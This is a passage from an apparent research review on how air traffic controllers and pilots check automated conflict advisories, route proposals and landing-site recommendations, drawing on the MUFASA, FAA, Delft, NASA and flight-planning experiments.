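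If that is right, an acceptance rate of 46% is consistent with good checking, because a controller who compares two proposals and carries out the better one accepts only half of them. The same percentage would mean something different for the MUFASA controllers, who had a single proposal and 15 seconds. The NASA figures also don't show that the controllers rejected the right proposals, because nobody independently judged whether each rejected solution was better or worse than its replacement.

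### A safe altitude that broke the rules

*Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration test of another tool with 12 certified controllers. The controllers worked in pairs, one handling the radar and the other assisting. When a controller opened a menu to change an aircraft's altitude, heading or speed, the tool ranked the options that would solve the conflict.

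The tool sometimes ranked an unsuitable altitude first because it did not account for direction of travel. By convention, eastbound aircraft fly at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands, which keeps opposing traffic apart. In the earlier example, the tool might have recommended that the eastbound aircraft climb from 35,000 to 36,000 feet, which would avoid the northbound aircraft but put the eastbound one at an altitude meant for westbound traffic.

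Controllers disregarded such proposals and chose another altitude. Hah and colleagues describe one case in which this took about 20 seconds longer than accepting a suitable proposal would have. The rejected proposal would have solved the predicted conflict, but it was an error by the standard that applies in a control room, and the controller caught it. Many rejections that look like stubbornness in other studies could have similar explanations that the researchers did not know to look for.

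In the questionnaires, controllers rated the number of "incorrect" solutions at an average of −0.25, close to neutral on a scale from −5 to 5, and the number of "unacceptable" solutions at −1.25. Neither average differed significantly from zero, so the contrast is only weak further evidence that controllers objected less to mistakes in the calculation than to advice that ignored how they have to work.

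Controllers said the tool was useful overall, and they saw fewer urgent conflict alerts when they had it, which suggests they dealt with problems earlier. The tool did not significantly change their workload or the time and distance aircraft flew. All of the controllers wanted more training, so practised users might get better results. Hah and colleagues did not analyse how often controllers used the solutions the tool offered, so the trial has no acceptance rate to compare with NASA's 46%.

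### The state of personalised advice

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore reviewed 16 papers from 2015 to 2024 in *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025). They concluded that matching advisories to controllers' preferences tends to increase acceptance. Only a few of the papers measured acceptance, so the evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. The clearest support comes from the MUFASA experiment. The trainee result was not significant, and MAHALO's results were mixed.

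Another study in the survey involved only two controllers. The more consistent controller accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to the one they would have used themselves. The other controller, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the first's approach because it seemed more efficient. Experience may make people less willing to accept unfamiliar advice, but these two controllers could have differed for many other reasons.

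Guleria and colleagues generated one advisory that copied the controller, one that minimised travel time and one that was a compromise between the two. They scored each candidate for similarity and efficiency, then combined the two scores using a chosen weight. According to the survey, controllers liked the copied solution best, the compromise almost as much and the purely efficient solution less. Small departures from a controller's habits may therefore save some flying time with little loss of acceptance.

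Personal models also still take a lot of data to build. Guleria's team recorded more than 570 conflicts to train models of two controllers, and those models could propose only heading changes. Other models in the survey also leave out altitude changes, which several studies found many controllers prefer. Students are a poor substitute for controllers in this work. After three hours of training, students in one experiment solved 19% of conflicts by changing speed, which professionals rarely do.

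The survey also warns that advice designed to win acceptance could become too persuasive and lead to dangerous decisions. It notes that researchers on air traffic tools have not yet given this problem much attention.

### Does matching improve checking?

Acceptance is useful because a controller who rejects an advisory has spent time reading it and still has to solve the conflict. A tool whose advisories are mostly rejected therefore adds work. Nor is it careless to approve a safe manoeuvre that one would have chosen anyway. But this doesn't show that matching advisories to controllers' own choices helps them recognise a bad one.

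Every advisory in the MUFASA experiment was workable, so the results give a hit rate but no misuse rate, and nobody can calculate sensitivity or bias from them. The table shows two possibilities that fit the MUFASA acceptance rates equally well. Its 20% acceptance rate for unsafe advisories that did not match the controllers' style is an assumption, used only for illustration.

| | Safe advisories accepted | Unsafe advisories accepted | d′ | c |
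|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory does not match | 57% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Advisory matches, and controllers only become readier to accept | 75% | 37% | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Advisory matches, and controllers judge better | 75% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.1 |

If familiarity only makes advisories more appealing, controllers could accept nearly twice as many unsafe ones. If it makes them easier to evaluate, controllers could accept more safe advisories without accepting more unsafe ones. The faster responses don't show which explanation is correct, since people respond faster both when a plan is easier to understand and when they look at it less.

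Westin and colleagues concede in their 2015 paper that advice matched to a controller's own solutions will sometimes reproduce human errors. Suppose a controller's usual solution would be unsafe in 50 of every 1,000 conflicts, a deliberately high figure. An agent that copied the controller perfectly would be wrong in the same 50, and its advice would look normal to the controller. If the agent were wrong just as often but for unrelated reasons, it and the controller would both be wrong in only two or three conflicts. In about 95 others, one would be right and the other wrong, and the disagreement would give the controller a reason to look again.

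Disagreement between an agent and a controller would be a weak warning, because an ordinary conflict has ten or more workable solutions and the two will often differ when both are right. Controllers who saw many harmless differences would probably learn to ignore them. This is the best argument that matching the agent to the controller could help with checking, because an unexpected proposal would stand out if the agent normally proposed what the controller expected. But it would help only if the agent departed from the controller's habits when those habits were unsafe, and an agent that simply copied the controller would not do that.

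In a safer design, the agent would first work out which manoeuvres are safe without using the controller's habits, then use the controller's preferences to choose among them. A controller who likes an 8-mile margin would get an 8-mile solution if one were available, but a habit of overlooking a third aircraft would not affect the advice. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend something similar. They say that imitation should not be the main aim, and that a system should explain its reasons when it goes against a controller's preference.

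They also found the greatest benefit from highly personal advice with little explanation, and infer that explanation is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing. Explanation may be unnecessary for getting controllers to accept an advisory. But controllers are asked to approve advisories in order to check whether they are right, and when a familiar manoeuvre comes with no explanation, they have little besides its familiarity to judge it by.

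Westin and colleagues also propose introducing new tools with advice that closely matches controllers' own solutions, then moving gradually towards better solutions as controllers come to trust the tools. This might overcome the initial reluctance, and controllers could learn more efficient techniques. But the early agreement would show only that the tool could imitate controllers. It would be poor evidence about the quality of the unfamiliar solutions that came later, when controllers would most need to check. Westin's thesis acknowledges the general danger that personalised systems can raise trust regardless of how reliable they are.

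Other experiments have tested whether controllers notice faulty advisories, but MUFASA and MAHALO did not set out to do so. A direct test could combine the two approaches by altering some matched and some unmatched advisories so that they solved the original conflict but sent the aircraft towards a third aircraft. Researchers could then see whether controllers approved more of the dangerous advisories when they would have chosen the manoeuvre themselves.

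## Air traffic control: noticing when the automation is wrong

An aid for air traffic controllers can fail to flag a conflict, or it can propose a manoeuvre that leads to one. The controller can inspect a proposed manoeuvre, but nothing prompts them to look for a conflict the aid has missed. To catch missed conflicts, they have to keep searching the traffic as if the aid were not there.

### When the aid misses a conflict

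Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. In the first of two experiments, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with a reliable aid for detecting conflicts than without one.

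In the second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it, so they evidently had the skill to find it. A single conflict is limited evidence for a general conclusion, but the participants were professionals doing a task close to their own job, which is rare in research on checking.

As with recommendations in the vehicle task, an aid can reduce vigilance and still lower the total number of mistakes. A study that averaged over all conflicts could therefore show a large benefit and no sign of the reduced vigilance.

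The kind of mistake an aid makes probably matters too. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) compared aids that tended to miss conflicts with aids that tended to give false alarms. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand. Their performance dropped significantly when the aid was imperfect, and there was a marginal trend for missed conflicts to do more harm than false alarms. Controllers felt more confident about working without automation after using the imperfect aid, so they seem to have realised that it was unreliable, but their performance still suffered.

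A later study by the same pair supports the same conclusion. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compares the study's results with unaided work. An aid that missed a third of conflicts but gave no false alarms made little difference to certified controllers' performance. An aid that caught every conflict, but was wrong in one alert out of four, improved their performance by about half a standard deviation. Controllers can deal with false alarms by checking only what the aid flags, but to find missed conflicts they have to check everything else.

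### How reliable is reliable enough?

Researchers often quote a rule of thumb that an aid must be right about 70% of the time to be worth having. Tatasciore and colleagues referred to this threshold when they chose a 75% reliable agent for the vehicle task. Rein and colleagues re-examined the rule using 34 comparisons from 12 studies and estimated the break-even point at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. That range is too wide to help a designer much.

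The estimate also depends heavily on two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from one research group using similar tasks, and without them there would have been no break-even point to estimate.

It is also unclear what "right 65% of the time" means in a control room. Suppose an aid watches 1,000 pairs of aircraft, ten of which are in conflict. It flags nine of the ten and 11 harmless pairs. If every harmless pair it leaves unflagged counts as a correct answer, the aid is 98.8% reliable. If those pairs are excluded, it is right in nine of the remaining 21 cases, or 43%. Both figures are accurate, but a controller who looks only at alerts will feel that the aid is wrong more often than not.

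Rein and colleagues found that the measured reliability of Conflict Probe, a US tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead, depended on how many correctly ignored aircraft pairs they counted. It was above the whole confidence interval when they counted a large set of these pairs and below it when they counted none. Reliability figures for planning agents need the same scrutiny, because a vendor can raise them by including easy cases.

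Most of this research concerns alerts. According to *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, imperfect automation is well documented for conflict alerts, but it is not known how far those findings apply to tools that also propose a solution. A controller given a proposed manoeuvre needs some way to tell if it is unsafe.

### Drawing the limits on an aircraft's movement

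Engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have developed the solution space diagram, a display for this purpose. It uses ecological interface design, an approach that shows operators the physical limits on what they can do and leaves the choice to them. The safety rings in the MUFASA experiment and its successors had a similar function.

The diagram appears around whichever aircraft the controller selects. Take two aircraft, A and B, at the same altitude, with A selected. The software builds the diagram as follows:

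1. It treats B as if it were standing still and works out which directions of relative motion would bring A within 5 nautical miles of it. These directions form a triangle with its tip at A, just wide enough to enclose a circle of 5 miles around B.
2. It shifts the triangle by B's velocity, because controllers give instructions as actual headings and speeds, not as motion relative to another aircraft.
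3. It cuts off everything outside a ring whose inner and outer edges are A's lowest and highest speeds.
4. It draws A's present heading and speed as an arrow from the centre.

If the arrow ends inside the triangle, the two aircraft will come too close to each other. The controller can solve the conflict by moving the arrow's tip to a clear part of the ring. Other aircraft add more triangles, and nearer aircraft produce wider ones. The triangle is about 29 degrees wide for an aircraft 20 miles away and 14 degrees wide for one 40 miles away.

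Radar does not supply all the data the diagram needs, so the software also uses information that aircraft broadcast about themselves. These broadcasts sometimes arrive late, and field studies have found position errors of up to 7.5 miles. The radar screen then shows an aircraft in one place while the diagram is based on a different position.

Suppose B is 20 miles due north of A and flying east, but its broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind. The software places B too far west, so it draws the triangle about 21 degrees too far to the left. About three quarters of the relative directions that actually lead to a conflict then look clear. An agent using the same data could recommend a turn into this false gap, and the diagram would show the turn as safe.

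The only evidence of the fault is that the triangle points the wrong way for B's position on the radar screen. This is fairly easy to see with two aircraft, but much harder with 11 aircraft and overlapping triangles, or when B is far away. At 50 miles the same error would swing the triangle by less than 9 degrees, and the Delft researchers judged that beyond this distance a person would not notice it.

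### Noticing a fault and accepting the advice anyway

Bijsterbosch (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design*, tested whether people would catch such faults more often if the display made it easier to match triangles with aircraft. The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft who knew the diagram well but had never worked as controllers. All of them had the diagram, but for eight of them, clicking on a triangle also highlighted its aircraft, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle.

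Participants supervised about 11 aircraft at a time and received 16 advisories over four short scenarios. In two of the scenarios, one aircraft's broadcast position was 7.5 miles behind its radar position, which made three of that scenario's four advisories wrong. Participants knew from their instructions and training that position errors could occur, but not how many aircraft would have one. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each advisory before the software carried it out. They also thought aloud, so the researchers could record who had identified the faulty aircraft and understood what was wrong with it.

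In complex traffic, significantly more people diagnosed the fault when they had the highlighting (p = 0.046), but the highlighting did not significantly increase the number of wrong advisories they rejected. Both groups often accepted wrong advice, and one person in each group rejected none of it.

The researchers found the explanation by watching participants work. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received an advisory, and many wanted to take control as soon as possible. Either accepting or rejecting the advisory unlocked the aircraft. Ten of the 16 participants used the buttons to gain control, then worked around the advice with their own commands. The "accept" button was above the "reject" button, which may have made it more convenient.

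Some recorded acceptances were therefore not misuse in the usual sense, because the participant meant to override the plan. They would still be dangerous in real traffic, because the aircraft would begin the unsafe turn before the controller corrected it. Button logs alone cannot distinguish this habit from blind trust. Designers could avoid the problem by letting operators take control without first responding to the proposal.

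Other participants noticed that something was wrong but misjudged what it was. They thought the faulty aircraft was off to one side of its reported track, which would make its triangle too wide or too narrow. They therefore believed the advisory was safe but left too much or too little room, so they accepted it and then adjusted the heading. They had to intervene again later because the real fault was still there. An operator who recognises an error but misunderstands it can therefore approve the plan for what seems a good reason.

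How participants searched may have mattered more than whether they had the highlighting. Three of the eight participants with highlighting began by clicking on the triangles near the proposed heading, which quickly identified the few aircraft that could make it unsafe. Two of the three rejected most of the wrong advice. The researchers had deliberately not taught this method. Three people are too few to show that it works, but it would be easy to test and is more specific than a reminder to check carefully.

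The benefit for diagnosis is also uncertain. Each group had only eight people, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so one result just under the usual 0.05 threshold could easily be luck. In simpler traffic with a fault, people with highlighting inspected more diagrams and took longer to respond, contrary to what the researchers expected. The highlighting seems to have helped them find alternatives to the advice as much as faults in it. A display that shows every workable manoeuvre may therefore also lead controllers to reject sound advice.

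### A second source and a second skill

A simpler tool can also help a controller catch a faulty plan. In a simulation with 192 participants, automation resolved conflicts but failed once. Some participants also had a separate function that highlighted conflicts and near misses. When the resolution failed and the highlighting still worked, they detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than participants with only the automatic resolution, and their miss rate was about 8 percentage points lower.

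This works only if the two functions can fail separately. If both used the same late broadcast, the highlighting would show no conflict and might reassure people that the faulty plan was safe. An independent check using older or cruder data could be more useful than a sophisticated one that shares the agent's inputs.

Manual skill also helps. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) measured how well 204 students could judge for themselves whether two aircraft would reach a crossing point at the same time. The students then supervised automation that handled conflicts partly or fully. When the automation failed, those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately.

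However, much of the variation between people was unrelated to this skill. This fits Metzger and Parasuraman's finding that skilled controllers did worse with a faulty aid than without one. Practice at working by hand is probably necessary for good checking, but an operator also has to look at the right aircraft at the right time.

### How advice slows down disagreement

Even an operator who looks at the right aircraft may be less likely to act on what they see if the aid disagrees. Psychologists study this with evidence-accumulation models, which explain which answer people choose and how long they take. In one common version, each possible answer has a counter that fills as the person takes in information, and the first counter to reach a set level determines the answer. Raising that level makes decisions slower and more careful, while clearer information fills the correct counter faster.

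Strickland, Loft and colleagues built such a model for people judging whether pairs of aircraft are in conflict, with or without an automated aid. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (2026) uses it as a teaching example. The aid's advice could act as extra evidence, filling the counter for the recommended answer faster, or it could inhibit the opposite answer, filling that counter more slowly. According to Gegoff and colleagues, the modelling showed that people inhibit decisions that disagree with a recommendation.

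An invented example, in which two aircraft are in conflict, shows how the two possibilities differ. Each counter must reach 100 units. Without an aid, the "conflict" counter fills at an average of 50 units a second and the "no conflict" counter at 30. The rates vary between decisions, with a standard deviation of 10. Advice changes one of the averages by 15. The table shows how long each counter takes at its average rate and how often the person answers correctly.

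| | "Conflict" counter | "No conflict" counter | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 2.0 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 92% |
| Aid is right, advice adds evidence | 1.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 99% |
| Aid is right, advice inhibits | 2.0 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 99% |
| Aid is wrong, advice adds evidence | 2.0 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 64% |
| Aid is wrong, advice inhibits | 2.9 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 64% |

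The share of correct answers is the same under both accounts, so choices alone cannot distinguish them, but response times differ. If advice adds evidence, people agree with the aid faster than they would have reached the same answer alone. If advice inhibits the alternative, agreeing takes about as long as it would without advice, and disagreeing takes longer.

In this example, sensitivity (d′) is about 2.8 with or without the aid. The advice shifts the bias (c) from 0 to about −1.1, a strong tendency to accept it. The person sees the aircraft just as clearly with the aid, but needs a larger mismatch between the aircraft and the aid's account before contradicting the aid.

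Inhibition makes time limits more dangerous. Someone with 2.5 seconds to answer would usually manage to say "conflict" in time without an aid, but often would not if wrong advice had slowed that answer. In a system that carries out its plan unless someone objects, this delay could let a bad plan through. Real controllers usually have much longer to answer, though they may spend most of that time on other aircraft.

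The model may also explain why the MUFASA controllers took about two seconds longer to reject an advisory than to accept it, though there are other possible reasons, such as the need to think of a replacement. Nobody has directly observed people "inhibiting" an answer. Researchers inferred it from the version of the model that best matches people's choices and response times.

### How well could a person and an aid do together?

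Slower disagreement is no bad thing if the aid is usually right. To judge whether people use an aid well, researchers need to know how well the two could do together. If a person and an aid judge independently, and someone combines their judgements in the best possible way, the sensitivity of the pair is:

d′ of the pair = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

A person and an aid, each with a d′ of 1.5, could reach about 2.12 together. If right and wrong cases are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, each alone would be correct 77% of the time, and the two together would be correct 86% of the time.

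The formula comes from weighting each impression by its d′ and adding the two. The better judge's impression adds more to the gap between right and wrong cases, while the random errors of the two partly cancel out. With the wrong weights, the pair can do worse than the better judge alone. A person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could reach 3.16 together, but only 2.83 if the person weighted both impressions equally.

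Several assumptions lie behind the benchmark:

- **Independent errors.** If the errors of two judges with a d′ of 1.5 have a correlation of 0.5, the best they can do together is 1.73. If they always err together, the second judge adds nothing.
- **Graded output from both.** The person has to know how strong the aid's evidence is, and not only which answer it favours. With a plain yes or no from the aid, the best possible result in the first example drops from 86% correct to about 84%, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.95.
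- **Bell curves of equal width.** The formula inherits this assumption from signal detection theory.
- **Known accuracy.** Whoever combines the judgements must know how good each judge is.

The Delft experiment shows that the assumption of independence can fail. An operator who judged an advisory by the diagram alone would rely on the same wrong position as the agent and make the same mistake. Only the radar screen provided independent evidence.

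In the vehicle task, the students in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment were right 89% of the time with recommendations. The formula gives them a ceiling of about 92%, but it requires graded output, and the agent named a vehicle without indicating how strong its evidence was. This lowers the ceiling to the 90% calculated earlier, if the students' errors were independent of the agent's.

### What coloured dots can reveal about checking plans

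In experiments published in 2017 and 2019, Bartlett and McCarley used a task that suits this kind of benchmark. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with help from an automated aid. The aid also showed how strong its evidence was, using a numerical rating, a percentage or odds, depending on the experiment. Odds of 39 to 1, for example, correspond to a 97.5% chance of being right.

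Tatasciore and colleagues report that this extra detail did not improve how people used the advice, whatever form it took. An ideal decision-maker would have gained from it, though perhaps only by a couple of percentage points, as in the example of the two judges.

In this kind of research, people with an aid usually do better than people without one, but fall short of what the best possible combination of person and aid would achieve. Gegoff and colleagues describe two opposite failings, giving recommendations too little weight and deferring to them uncritically. Both lower the joint performance of person and aid, so a designer cannot tell from a shortfall alone whether to make people more trusting or more sceptical.

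A dot task is good for measuring how people combine their own impression with advice, because the right answer is certain, each decision takes seconds, and researchers can measure the person and the aid separately before pairing them. If people combine impression and advice poorly even in this task, there is little reason to expect them to do it perfectly in a control room.

A dot-counting task cannot show how well people find a flaw in a plan, because an image of dots has no hidden assumption to uncover, and looking longer mostly sharpens the same impression. A controller who sees that a triangle points away from its aircraft has found a single fact that makes the advisory unsafe, however confident the agent is. The controller should then reject the advisory outright rather than take a weighted average of the two judgements. The controller also has to find another manoeuvre, a step that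 dot counting does not involve.

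## Flight planning: earlier tests of route and landing proposals

A flawed plan often rests on a hidden assumption, and an operator who spots it still has to find a better plan. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment in which 30 airline pilots faced both problems while steering simulated flights around bad weather. The software in this and other early aviation studies is out of date, but the studies are still useful evidence about how people treat a planner's proposals.

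### A route between two storms

Layton and colleagues compared three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots on each:

- With sketching only, the pilot drew a route on a map one waypoint at a time, and the tool worked out fuel use, arrival time and suitable altitudes.
- With proposals on request, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the planning agent for the shortest route within them.
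- With automatic proposals, the pilot had all of these functions, but the agent also displayed a route at the start. It looked for one with no forecast turbulence or rain.

All 30 pilots could call up the same weather information, including the current radar picture and a one-hour forecast.

Scattered thunderstorms lay across the planned route of a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The agent automatically proposed an eastern route between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged. A western route was better, although it had some turbulence.

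The agent proposed the eastern route because it treated the forecast as certain. Suppose the forecast shows a 20-mile gap between two storms, and the predicted edge of each storm is typically off by about 10 miles (one standard deviation). If the two errors are independent, the gap has about an 8% chance of closing. An agent that ignores these errors assumes there will be no rain in the gap and rates it as highly as open sky.

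The strictest limits also produced the more dangerous route. The agent proposed going west when pilots allowed light turbulence and rain, but if they allowed none, it ruled out that route and proposed flying between the storms.

The table shows the number of pilots out of ten on two of the flights. On the other flight, from Oakland to Joliet, the agent's proposal to pass north of a line of storms was sound.

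| | Sketching only | Proposals on request | Automatic proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cheyenne: planned routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Oakland: missed the better northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, based on four pilots against one. If the design made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about three times in ten. The result is cause for concern, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

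On the Oakland flight, the pilots who missed the northern route went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots who could only sketch never looked at the map of winds, so they did not know they would face headwinds. Over the two flights, the sketching group made five poor choices and each of the other groups made four. The totals are almost equal, but flying into a thunderstorm is much more serious than arriving late. These two flights also make the agent look worse than it was, because its proposal was reasonable on three of the four flights in the experiment.

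### How pilots examined alternatives and still chose badly

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic proposal planned a route in another direction on the Cheyenne flight, significantly more than in the other groups. Several looked at the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight, and rejected it. They then returned to the proposed route because they had no other alternative in mind.

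The comparison favoured the eastern route, because the agent had chosen it to avoid forecast turbulence and these pilots judged the routes by turbulence. They did not ask what would happen if the storms moved differently, which was the eastern route's main weakness. One pilot who had asked the agent for a proposal found turbulence on a western route too, but planned to fly that part at a higher altitude and chose to go west.

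Some pilots chose poorly for reasons other than misjudging the finished routes. One pilot who accepted the automatic proposal said afterwards that the western route was preferable, as did the only sketching pilot who went east. The sketching pilot had chosen his route one waypoint at a time, avoiding the nearest storm at each step, and had never compared the two directions as a whole. Some pilots also planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map when they should have used current weather.

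A flight from Portland to the Chicago area gives the clearest evidence of how a proposal can change what people notice. All 30 pilots chose routes north of the storms. Of the 20 who could get a proposal from the agent, 18 took its route, compared with two of the ten who sketched routes. Six of the sketching pilots stayed farther from the storms. A difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than four experiments in a thousand.

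The pilots who sketched had to decide where to go after a waypoint north of the storms. They could turn towards their destination and pass close to the forecast storms, or continue further before turning. To choose, they zoomed in on that part of the map, and some then wondered aloud whether the storms might move. Most of the pilots given a finished proposal looked at it on the national map, saw that it avoided the storms and accepted it. Both routes were reasonable on this flight, but the habit of questioning the forecast would have been valuable on the flight to San Antonio.

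The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic proposals would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they did not foresee this difference on the Portland flight. They admit that they too had overlooked the uncertainty of the weather. They also object to explaining the results as "overreliance", because a designer cannot tell from that word which part of the display led people to overlook something.

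In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on the same 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground. They concluded that a recommendation given early in a person's own evaluation influences how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives.

The pilot results are weaker evidence that timing is what matters. Pilots who had to ask for a proposal took the agent's route on the Portland flight as often as those who received one automatically, and nearly as many chose the poor route on the Cheyenne flight. Making people request a proposal may therefore offer little protection if they ask before thinking about the problem.

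Later experiments, on the vehicle task and with qualified air traffic controllers, again showed that a faulty aid could lead people away from an answer they could have found alone. None of them repeated the pilots' task, so the 40% figure for pilots who chose the poor route is not a general estimate of how often people misuse such aids.

Layton and colleagues suggested that the agent offer the best route in each direction, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warned that people might then consider only the routes on offer. More recent work has removed the recommendation altogether. For example, a 2024 study compared recommendations with continuous support for pilots choosing a diversion airport.

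### Agreeing to more than one intended

Even if a pilot agrees with the aim of a plan, the automation may carry it out in an unexpected way. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied this problem with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Under management by consent, the automation may act only after the operator has agreed.

The pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, and the pilots had to notice it in time to refuse the proposed action or intervene. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, a 1999 paper on this research, Olson and Sarter distinguish two main kinds:

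- In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft.
- In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction badly. It may do less than the pilot expects, do more, or do it in an undesirable way.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at noticing implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

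Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation that does too much. A controller moves an arriving aircraft to a parallel runway, and the pilot enters the new runway in the flight management computer. Some of these computers then delete every altitude restriction on the approach, because their designers assumed that a new runway would usually mean landing from the opposite direction. The controller still expects the aircraft to meet the restrictions. The pilot confirms that the runway has changed but may not notice that the restrictions are gone.

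Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check whether the system has done what they expected. This is a good way to notice that an expected change is missing, but it is poor at revealing extra changes, because a pilot who sees the expected change has no reason to look for another. A display could help by listing everything a proposal would change, including deletions.

Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed to spot an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

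Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which some pilots had a system that automatically loaded instructions into the aircraft's computers. These pilots were less likely than the others to notice when an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude higher than their own. When the aircraft climbed, some responded late or began looking for a fault in the autopilot. Loading the instruction by hand would have given them a reason to read the number and compare it with their altitude.

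The evidence that pilots missed many conflicts is stronger than the evidence that some kinds were harder to notice than others. Each descent had its own conflict, so some kinds may have seemed harder only because they occurred in harder situations.

Tatasciore and Loft later found that time pressure did the same harm in the vehicle task. But the vehicle and convoy experiments did not test whether people notice unrequested side effects, because accepting a plan meant only choosing a vehicle or a route.

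*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, in which the automation asks the pilot before acting. Pilots preferred it mainly because it gave them control. Under high time pressure or workload, they were more inclined to let the automation start actions by itself. That would save effort, but pilots would no longer be asked for consent at the times when they were most likely to miss a problem.

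### Explaining a landing site

Rejecting a sound proposal can be dangerous too. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner proposes runways for an aircraft that has to divert, based on the estimated risk of the flight there, the approach and the landing. In an early test, it generally helped pilots make quicker and better decisions in very poor weather. But many pilots preferred long runways, even when a shorter one had better weather and winds. Pilots who chose a worse option with a longer runway tended to have fatal crashes in the simulator.

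Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, tested whether explanations would help. Their report gives the full results of an experiment that Lyons and colleagues published in 2016. Twelve airline pilots each worked through six diversions near Denver, rating the safety of the proposed options and ranking them. They used three displays:

- The simplest gave the weather, runway and route, along with the facilities at each airport.
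- Another added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 34%.
- The fullest also gave reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

Trust was significantly higher with the fullest display than with the simplest, and the pilots' safety ratings were closer to the planner's. All 12 pilots preferred the fullest display. However, the simplest display did not show the planner's ratings, and the options appeared in random order. Pilots who saw the ratings could copy them, so closer agreement does not show that they judged safety better.

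The more useful test was three diversions in which the pilots had information that the planner lacked. In one, a passenger was seriously ill. The planner had no information about the passenger and did not take medical facilities into account, so the runway it ranked safest was not necessarily the best choice. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

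| | Facts only | Chance of success added | Reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and planner had the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilot knew more than the planner | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Overall, pilots followed the planner's order significantly less when they had information it lacked, so they were using that information. In the IMPACT experiments, people could also correct an agent that lacked a fact, and a fuller display helped them do so.

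The rise to 0.42 with the fullest display could be evidence of the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been so convincing that pilots agreed when they should not have. But the differences between displays were not significant, and each figure in the table comes from only about 12 rankings. The pilots may also have disagreed about how much the extra facts mattered.

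The researchers had no independent answer to compare the pilots' rankings with, so they built their "expert" ranking by pooling the participants' rankings. When the pilots knew more than the planner, their agreement with this pooled ranking was 0.72 with the simplest display and 0.48 with the fullest, although the differences between displays were again not significant. If the explanations had misled many pilots in the same way, the pooled ranking would have contained the same mistake.

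### More trust and fewer checks

In 2016, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a later version of the planner and recorded what people checked (*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*). Twelve pilots acted as ground operators, each working under time pressure to find landing sites for six aircraft at once. The planner recommended a runway for each aircraft. As before, there were three displays: one gave the basic facts, one gave an estimated chance of success, and one gave that estimate with reasons.

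Pilots reported more trust and checked less as the displays explained more. They opened the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation 62% to 65% of the time with the simplest display, compared with 28% to 44% with the other two. Once a display showed the estimated chance of success, adding reasons made little difference to how often pilots checked.

The estimate also affected whether pilots looked for alternatives. In every group of six aircraft, three were low-risk, with an option that had at least an 80% chance of success, and three were high-risk, with no option better than 65%. Pilots with the simplest display explored other options for about three quarters of both the low-risk and high-risk aircraft. When pilots could see the estimate, they explored other options for about three quarters of the high-risk aircraft but fewer than two in five of the low-risk ones.

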